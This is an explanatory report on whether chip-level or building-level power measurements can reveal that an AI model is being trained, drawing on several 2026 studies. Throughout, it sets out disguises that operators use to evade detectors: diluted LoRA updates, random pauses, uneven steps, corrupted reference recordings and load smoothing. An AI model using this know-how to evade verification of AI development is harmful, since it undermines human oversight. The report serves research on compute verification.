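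## Can power measured at a chip show whether it is training a model?

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so an energy total can't separate them. But they do that arithmetic in a different order, which changes how a chip's power rises and falls from moment to moment. Three studies published in 2026 tested whether software can recognise training from these changes on a single chip or server. It usually can, but if an operator disguises the work, the result depends heavily on what the verifier has seen before.

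### What a training step does to a chip's power

A typical layer of a language model needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass. The backward pass needs two, one to work out how the layer's parameters should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. This is why the backward pass lasts longer than the forward pass in the power traces that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-PowerTrace*. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* reports that the forward pass took 29–34% of the time and the backward pass 58–65% for six language models trained on A100s. Updating the parameters and synchronising the chips took about 3–11%.

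The update, also called the optimiser step, does very little arithmetic but changes every parameter. With Adam, the most common method, the chip reads and writes four numbers per parameter: the parameter itself, the adjustment from the backward pass and two running averages of past adjustments. If each number takes two bytes, reading and writing all four moves 16 bytes per parameter, the figure in *FORGE* (2026). For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 128 gigabytes. An H200's memory can transfer at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update takes at least 27 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle meanwhile. Moving data draws much less power than computing, according to measurements in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), so the chip's power dips briefly at each update.

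Inference has no backward pass or weight update, but its power draw also varies. The chip first processes the prompt in a short burst of intense computation (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Decode takes longer and draws less power because it is memory-bound. Wang and colleagues found that when a server handles a fixed number of requests that start together, the requests also finish at similar times and the pattern repeats. A regular power pattern therefore doesn't prove that a chip is training a model.

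A high power reading doesn't prove that a chip is training a model either, because processing long prompts also held a chip at its power limit in the same recordings. Rahman and Tajdari tried to distinguish training from other work by the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. They tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 35% had ratios within the range for training.

One argument is that training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it, a physical constraint that operators can't escape. But power measurements alone don't show how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens could use the same energy, so a detector has to look for the pattern of the work.

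### Detecting training from the chip's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari recorded their nine signals, including power and memory use, once a second on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They collected 1,404 runs, of which 446 were ordinary training, 421 disguised training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

They then fitted a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows of readings, detecting 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. One reading a second is too slow to show a dip of a few tens of milliseconds, so the classifier must rely on slower patterns, such as how power and memory use change together. The result is good evidence that telemetry as a whole can reveal training, but it doesn't show how well power alone would work.

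The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When fitted to eight of the nine GPU models and tested on undisguised work on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate, whichever model was left out. But a classifier fitted to just one consumer card often did worse than random guessing on data-centre chips.

The researchers tested disguises in five rounds. In each round, they invented new ways to hide training, then refitted the classifier with examples of them. The table shows how much disguised training the classifier caught before it had seen any disguises, and after it had seen other disguises but not the one being tested.

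| Kind of disguise | No disguises seen | Other disguises seen |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations, on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Training spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with access to the classifier | – | 43–87% |

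The classifier caught every disguise it had seen examples of. Across disguises it hadn't seen, it caught 95.2% on average, or 92.2% including those designed with access to the classifier. A verifier would therefore want to keep its classifier secret and collect as many disguises as possible, while an operator would want to use an unpublished disguise.

The high scores on several GPUs are encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, and the communication between them gives the classifier more patterns to recognise. But the largest test used eight GPUs in one server, and none of the disguises used custom GPU code. The results also depend on the operator being unable to forge the telemetry.

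Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU. On a desktop computer, several kept the CPU so busy that everything except the GPU drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during undisguised AI and scientific work. A meter on the whole machine can detect this increase, which doesn't appear in the GPU's telemetry.

### Detecting training from a probe on the cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power without the operator's software by clamping a probe around the supply cable of one H200. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in three kinds of training and in inference, plus 25 kinds of non-AI calculation. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in the data used to fit it. Always guessing "training" would have been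 right 55% of the time.

Wherever possible, Gargiulo and Kulp used the same batch size (the amount of data processed at once) for training and inference with each language model, so the classifier couldn't rely on a difference in batch size. However, all the inference they recorded was prompt reading, whereas a real service spends much of its time generating text.

The probe registers only changes in current, so the update appears as a quiet period in its signal. Nearly all the useful information was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second. Cutting the sampling rate from about 10 million to 38,000 readings a second lowered the accuracy only from 97% to 95%. A verifier could therefore use a much slower probe, which might also worry operators less.

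They then made 680 recordings of training with four disguises. For three of the four, a classifier trained on the other three disguises caught at least 99% of the training. For the fourth, which mixes inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it caught 48–88%, depending on the test. LoRA uses little compute because it adjusts a finished model by training a small number of added parameters. The LoRA update takes up only about 1% of the recording, so it hardly affects a classifier that uses averages over all five seconds.

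Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single update. It calculates

$$\text{dip depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal}}{\text{median of the signal}}$$

A steady signal gives a value near 0. The disguised LoRA recordings typically gave 0.68, well above the alarm thresholds of 0.32 to 0.47. The rule also checks that most of the remaining signal is at low frequencies, because an idle chip is also quiet but has a different mix of frequencies. With this rule, detection rose to at least 98%. But the rule was written for the disguise it was tested on, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would work against an operator who had planned for it.

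LoRA was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari, and it accounts for the 43% figure. These low figures matter less for rules about frontier training than they might seem to, because developers use LoRA to adapt existing models and don't normally train large ones from scratch with it.

Disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69% on the four models Gargiulo and Kulp tested. At that rate, a 100-day run would take between 139 and 326 days, or the operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in 100 days. For three of the four disguises, the slowdown was smallest on the largest model, so it might be smaller still at frontier scale. But that model was also the only mixture-of-experts model, which could equally explain the difference.

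### Checking against declared work

Classifying a workload as training requires knowing what training looks like. A verifier with a list of the operator's declared work can instead check whether the chip is doing that work. Scher and Thiergart outlined this approach in 2024, and Kimpson (2026) tested it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a similar probe on one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings.

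The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text, all with a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of that work alone. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any recording that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 95% of a second set of declared-work recordings stayed below. The monitor scored five-second windows of current, starting a new window every second, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold.

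On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in work declared as inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In separate tests with five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, although it had never been given an example of training. None of the disguises adapted to the monitor, and they didn't include the diluted LoRA that caused trouble in the other two studies.

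The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip ran inference for the other 28.5 minutes (0.475 hours), and the monitor raised no false alarms in that time. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is $e^{-0.475\lambda}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ reaches 6.3. The true rate during inference could therefore be as high as about six an hour.

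The check also depends entirely on its reference recordings, and Kimpson found that errors in them could make it fail, sometimes without the verifier noticing. When the recordings used to fit the model and those used to set the threshold both left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which the verifier would notice. When the recordings used to fit the model contained only text generation but those used to set the threshold also included idling, the idle recordings scored so high that they pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms, so the verifier would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

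A dishonest operator could cause the same silent failure by training while the verifier makes its recordings. Training in 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold was enough to hide the disguised run that most resembled declared work. A verifier can test for such failures by having the chip run known training and checking that the alarm goes off. The monitor that lacked idle recordings failed this test, flagging only 0.17% of the known training. The monitor with the corrupted threshold passed, because ordinary training is easier to recognise than the disguised run and still set off the alarm, so the tests have to include training that closely resembles the declared work.

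Recording references on a single day isn't enough, either. Small references recorded in one session flagged an average of 29% of the same declared work on other days.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Classifier | Check against declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings needed | Training, inference and other work | Every kind of declared work |
| What an alarm suggests | The chip is training | The chip is doing something undeclared |
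| Undeclared non-AI work | Usually no alarm | Alarm |
| What a disguise has to achieve | Look unlike training | Look like the declared work |
| Main weakness | Disguises and honest work it hasn't seen | Incomplete or corrupted recordings |

Kimpson compared the check directly with trained classifiers. A classifier fitted to recordings from the same chip did almost as well as the check, but classifiers fitted to recordings from elsewhere did much worse. Kimpson rebuilt two of these from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. The one fitted without disguised examples missed one of three hidden training runs completely. The one fitted with them caught all three, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The comparison is a little unfair to the rebuilt classifiers, because the recording equipment wasn't identical and they were only 91% accurate on the original data. It still shows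 that a high score in one laboratory doesn't guarantee a usable detector in another.

The declared-work check avoids this problem because the verifier makes the recordings on the operator's own chips, but it requires the operator to declare all its work. That may be practical for a data centre that serves a few models. A cloud company whose customers run whatever they like could hardly produce such a list, so a classifier suits it better.

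An alarm from the check is also weaker evidence of training. Kimpson's monitor reacted as strongly to undeclared non-AI work as to training, and it flagged a run that calculated updates and discarded them all. An alarm gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, much as an anomaly does in nuclear inspections.

### False alarms at scale

In April 2026, before these three studies appeared, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power. The rates in the three studies seem low, but they could still produce many false alarms in a large data centre, where a detector would make millions of classifications.

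Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 chips with a classifier that has Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. Each chip produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds a day. If 100 of the chips are secretly training:

1. Those 100 chips produce 288,000 windows a day, and the classifier flags 98.9% of them, or about 285,000.
2. The other 9,900 chips produce 28.5 million windows, and the classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of them, or about 872,000.
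3. Only 285,000 of the 1.16 million flags are correct, or 25%.

In general, if a share $p$ of the chips are training, the classifier catches a share $r$ of training windows and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the probability that a flag is correct is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

| Share of chips secretly training | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
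| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

A verifier can avoid many false alarms by waiting for repeated flags from the same chip. If the errors were independent, an honest chip would almost never have most of its windows flagged over an hour. But errors of this kind often come from particular workloads, such as the prompt reading that one classifier always mistook for training. If the 3.06% consists of a few honest jobs that always resemble training, about 300 of the 10,000 chips will be flagged however long the verifier watches.

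Large runs are easier to find than these figures suggest. If 3,000 of the chips were training, the classifier would flag about 3,180 at any moment, about ten times the 306 it would flag at an honest site. If only 100 were training, it would flag about 400, but an honest site would produce about the same number if a change in workload raised its false alarm rate from 3% to 4%.

The declared-work check needs much longer tests to show how well it would work at this scale. It raised one false alarm in 8.35 idle hours, which, if typical, would mean about 1,200 an hour across 10,000 idle chips. To show with 95% confidence that each chip raises no more than one false alarm a year, a verifier would need about three chip-years of declared work without a false alarm, such as 1,000 chips running for 26 hours. Even at that rate, inspectors would have about 27 false alarms a day to investigate across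 10,000 chips.

### Chips that help to train a model without training

In reinforcement learning, part of training is inference, because the model generates the attempts it learns from. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step's time. In the paper's own figures, generation's share was 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with long chains of reasoning.

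When the same chips handle both generation and training updates, a monitor will eventually detect an update. But developers can also run generation on separate chips, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues describe those chips' work as functionally identical to large-scale inference, and it used 87% of the energy in the last stages of training the 32B reasoning model. Because these chips never run a backward pass or an update, a classifier would correctly label them as not training. If the operator had declared them as serving users, the declared-work check would probably accept them too.

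The chips have to receive new parameters as the model learns, whereas a model that serves the public may stay the same for weeks. Frequent updates of this kind would be a better clue than anything in the power trace, but the verifier would have to monitor the network to see them.

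## Can a meter at the building's supply show that training is under way?

A meter on a data centre's supply records only the total power of thousands of chips. When the chips do unrelated work, some draw more power while others draw less, so the total stays fairly smooth. In a large training run, the chips' power use rises and falls together, so the whole building's load swings.

### Why the load swings

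In each step of a large training run, the chips exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. Training is usually synchronous, meaning that no chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, explain that a chip can draw close to its rated power while computing and close to its idle power while exchanging results. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop in an H100's power draw at 80%, within milliseconds.

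The swing in total power grows in proportion to the number of chips if their power draws rise and fall together, but only with the square root of that number if they vary independently. If each of 10,000 chips varies by 300 watts, the total varies by 3 megawatts in the first case and about 30 kilowatts in the second. The chips don't have to be perfectly synchronized to produce a large swing. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that racks at Meta's 150-megawatt site reach their peaks milliseconds apart. Those gaps hardly blur a cycle that lasts about a second.

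Choukse and colleagues, of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, recorded the power draw of a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). They write that a single data centre's load can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* gives a higher figure in its account of warnings from NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid. It reports that a large data centre's demand may fall by 300 megawatts in moments between phases of training.

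Grid operators have also seen oscillations from computing loads. CIGRE USNC (2025) lists incidents up to May 2025, including one on the Texas grid and one at a data centre served by Dominion, a utility in Virginia, but doesn't say what the chips were doing. Cuthrell (2026) reports in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* that NERC issued its most serious level of alert in May 2026, after significant oscillations and sudden losses of computing load.

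### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a verifier could recognise training by this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one using a model of training power from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*.

In the simulation, one training run accounts for 90% of the peak computing power. Four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Step $i$ of the main run lasts

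$$T_i = \frac{1}{f_0\,g_i\,(1+\xi_i)}$$

seconds. Here $f_0$ is the run's basic rhythm, between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, $\xi_i$ is a random variation of about 10% from step to step, and $g_i$ is a slow drift. The chips compute for 55% to 80% of each step, and then their power falls by about 30%. For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues simulated the same building with inference in place of the main run. Inference makes the power vary too, but at no particular frequency.

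The rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1% to 2%. A simple test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz.

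Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a changing frequency:

1. The tracker cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It divides each strength by the frame's median and takes the logarithm. The result, $L$, is positive for frequencies that stand out.
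4. It finds the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score.
5. It reports training if the score is above a threshold that only 1% of windows exceed when inference replaces the main run.

The score is

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\,\max\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_j(k_j) \;-\; \sum_{j=2}^{36} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\,\right]$$

where $k_j$ is the number of the frequency that the path occupies in frame $j$. The second sum charges the path 1 for every move to a neighbouring frequency. A drifting rhythm is strong enough to pay for a few such moves. In inference, the strongest frequencies are scattered at random, so a path that follows them has to pay for large jumps.

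There are about $10^{49}$ possible paths, but the tracker doesn't have to check them all. At each frequency in each frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, because a worse path to the same point can't be part of the best overall path.

The tracker caught every run with drift up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% with the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz.

### How fast does the meter have to be?

Those detection rates are for a meter that takes 20 readings a second. In a separate test, 2 readings a second worked almost as well, but a meter taking 1 reading a second detected only 33% of runs.

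The meter also mustn't average over too long a period. Averaging over $\tau$ seconds shrinks a swing at frequency $f$ to

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

of its true size. At 1 Hz, half a second of averaging leaves 64% of the swing, and a full second leaves nothing, because each reading then covers one complete cycle. Many existing meters are therefore unsuitable. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over a second, and a utility meter that stores a total every 15 minutes can't show the rhythm at all.

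The tracker may also be searching too narrow a frequency band. Choukse and colleagues say power can drop anywhere from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. The Swiss model Apertus trained on 4,096 chips at about 325 TFLOP/s each. At that speed, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 5 seconds for a training step on 16 million tokens, or 0.2 Hz, below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but the published detection rates wouldn't necessarily apply.

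### What a disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the main run, at 46 settings in all. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. At two of the other three, the operator added random pauses, which hid at most 24% of five-minute windows and made training take at least 2.6 times as long.

Varying the amount of work in each step was more effective. It didn't reduce the number of tokens processed per second, but the model learned less from each token. The researchers tested one version that also made the steps larger on average, and later one that kept the average size the same.

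| | Larger steps on average | Same average size |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |

(Loss is a measure of the model's prediction errors.)

The tracker can miss the run in most windows and still catch most runs because the verifier combines evidence from many windows. Raising an alarm on single windows would be impractical, since a 1% false alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at each building. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 windows without the main run. If a share $p$ of them score at least as high, the window gets a value of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. The verifier multiplies these values together and raises an alarm when the product passes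 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 gets about 35, so two in a row are enough. A window ranked in the middle gets 0.7, which lowers the product.

In 2,000 simulated days without the main run, this test raised three false alarms. However, it failed to detect 13% of the runs with uneven steps of the same average size within the day. For nearly all of these, the product wasn't growing on average, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

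The penalty figures come from training a model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. Retuning the training settings reduced the penalty only from 93% to 81%. Nobody knows whether it would be similar for a model thousands of times larger. If it were still 93%, a run that normally used 98 gigawatt-hours would need about 189, and the meter would also record the extra energy.

### Simulated traces and other rhythmic loads

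All these detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues note that they couldn't check it numerically against data from a whole facility, because operators keep that data private. The inference model has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how serving software works and haven't compared it with measured power. If power use during real inference has a rhythm of its own, the false alarm rate could be much higher than 1%.

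One of the disguise tests is also easier for the tracker than it looks. The tracker still detected every run when the main run's share of the power fell as low as 20%. But the simulation gave the freed power to the smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which also have rhythms, so the tracker may have been detecting those jobs.

Measurements of a single chip can't replace the missing facility data. On one busy A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because a chip working alone never has to wait for other chips.

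Other periodic loads also look like training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that train nothing, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive non-AI program and a power controller that switches up and down. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from every load as training. Another load runs complete training steps and discards the results. No power meter could distinguish this load from real training at any sampling rate, because the chips draw the same power either way.

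More ordinary loads would cause trouble in practice. Chips that process a large batch of documents in lockstep may produce a similar rhythm, and so may small training jobs that the rules allow. The rhythm alone doesn't show how large a run is. A verifier could record the frequencies that a building's equipment normally produces and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with noise from their instruments, but it would then miss training at those frequencies.

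### When engineers remove the signal

Operators have good reasons other than concealment to smooth the load. Slow swings in power can set off oscillations along transmission lines, and faster ones can damage the shafts of power-station turbines. Choukse and colleagues describe how a utility may limit swings within a critical frequency range. Their example, 0.1 to 20 Hz, includes the tracker's whole search band.

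One remedy is built into newer chips such as NVIDIA's GB200, whose operator can set a power floor of up to 90% of the rated power. The chip then draws at least that much while it waits. When Choukse and colleagues simulated this floor on their training recording, energy use rose by 10.5%. The chip can also briefly exceed its rated power by 10%, which leaves a range of at least 20% of the rated power for swings, so a 100-megawatt job couldn't meet a 10-megawatt limit this way. Kimpson and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining swing could still be detectable. One of their eight disguises was to raise the power between bursts of computation, and the tracker detected every run that used it.

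Software can go further by giving the chips pointless calculations to do during the gaps. Meta's version can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* says this software "completely mitigated" the pulses from training on a large cluster. If Meta judged this from its usual rack readings, which average over a second, a small swing near 1 Hz could have gone unnoticed. The pointless calculations would also inflate an energy-based estimate of training compute.

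Batteries or capacitors can smooth the load without wasting so much energy. They charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute. *EasyRider* describes a power supply for racks that turns a sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Smoothing the training rhythm alone takes little storage. Suppose a cluster draws 40 megawatts for two-thirds of a second and 28 megawatts for the next third. The average is 36 megawatts, so the storage has to supply 4 megawatts for two-thirds of a second, or about 0.7 kWh. But it also has to absorb 8 megawatts while charging and withstand a charging cycle every second for months.

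A verifier can get around energy storage by putting the meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still swings, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too. Moving the meter doesn't help with power floors or pointless calculations, because these change the power the chips draw.

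A smooth load is therefore poor evidence that a building isn't training a model, and it will become poorer as more utilities demand smoothing.

### Asynchronous and multi-site training

In asynchronous training, chips don't wait for one another, so their power needn't fall at the same moment. Choukse and colleagues say this avoids the power swings but can make the model less accurate or slower to train. They still urge developers to explore less synchronous methods, for the sake of the grid. If those methods improve, the signal could weaken even if nobody is trying to hide it.

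Kimpson and colleagues designed the tracker only for synchronous training. They also tested their three classifiers on a simulated "asynchronous" run, and detection ranged from 47% to 100%. However, that run still had a rhythm, if an irregular one, and fully asynchronous chips might have no common rhythm.

When training is spread over several sites, each building's load should still swing if the chips inside it work in step, and a verifier with a meter at every site could look for that rhythm. The method would miss any site without a trusted meter. Sites that exchange results after every step might share a rhythm, which would suggest that they were working on one model. If they exchange results less often, their rhythms could drift apart. Kimpson and colleagues simulated only one building, so their results don't show how well this would work across several.

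### What outsiders have found in grid data

Two studies from 2026 searched public records for the effects of AI development, without access to the data centres. Both started from already known models.

*The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training* (Choi, 2026), a Columbia University thesis, used hourly emissions from US power plants. Choi first worked out where and when Google had probably trained its models. PaLM, for example, used 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, and Google announced in May 2022 that a site in Oklahoma had a cluster of about 9,000. Choi then used movements in local electricity prices to identify the power plants closely connected to each site, and compared them with a weighted group of more distant plants that had followed a similar trend before the training.

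Between November 2021 and February 2022, when Google was probably training PaLM and an earlier model, GLaM, carbon dioxide emissions from the closely connected coal plants in the Oklahoma region rose by 113,000 to 151,000 tonnes per plant per month. In Iowa, where Choi thinks Google partly trained Gemini 1.0, they rose by 105,000 to 160,000 tonnes in June and July 2023. Total emissions from gas plants there didn't rise.

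These effects look far too large to have come from the training runs. At 192 watts each, 9,000 TPU v4 chips draw 1.7 megawatts. Even if the rest of the site tripled that, a month's electricity would be about 3.8 gigawatt-hours, and generating it from coal would emit roughly 3,800 tonnes. The estimated increase at each Oklahoma plant is 30 to 40 times that. Some other change near those plants seems more likely to have caused most of the increase. The dates are also uncertain. In Iowa the argument is partly circular, because Choi uses a rise in the regional load as evidence that training was under way.

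Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, compared areas around AI developers' data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large models. They found worse power quality near the data centres, equivalent to 0.5 to 1 extra outages a year, and wholesale electricity prices up to 25% higher in the most affected zone of PJM, a grid in the eastern United States. Near data centres with their own generators, power quality was better. They also estimated that nearby fossil-fuel generation rose, but they give the rise as hundreds of gigawatt-hours in the paper's highlights and as terawatt-hours in its introduction.

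Golden and colleagues checked their results against random dates and locations, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But they had verified training details for only four models and relied mainly on release dates. A release usually comes after training and brings many new users, so the effects could largely reflect inference. An average over many releases also can't show whether a particular data centre was training at a particular time.

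Fast sensors on the grid may be more useful to a verifier. Vanfretti (2026) studied unexpected power swings at a substation serving a data centre on Dominion's grid. In longer recordings from synchrophasors, devices that typically measure the grid 30 or 60 times a second, the swings resembled a load switching up and down more than an instability in the grid. They had first looked like an instability because they appeared after a nearby line failed. Synchrophasors are fast enough to follow a rhythm near 1 Hz, and the grid operator can install them without entering the data centre. Vanfretti didn't identify the work that caused the cycling.
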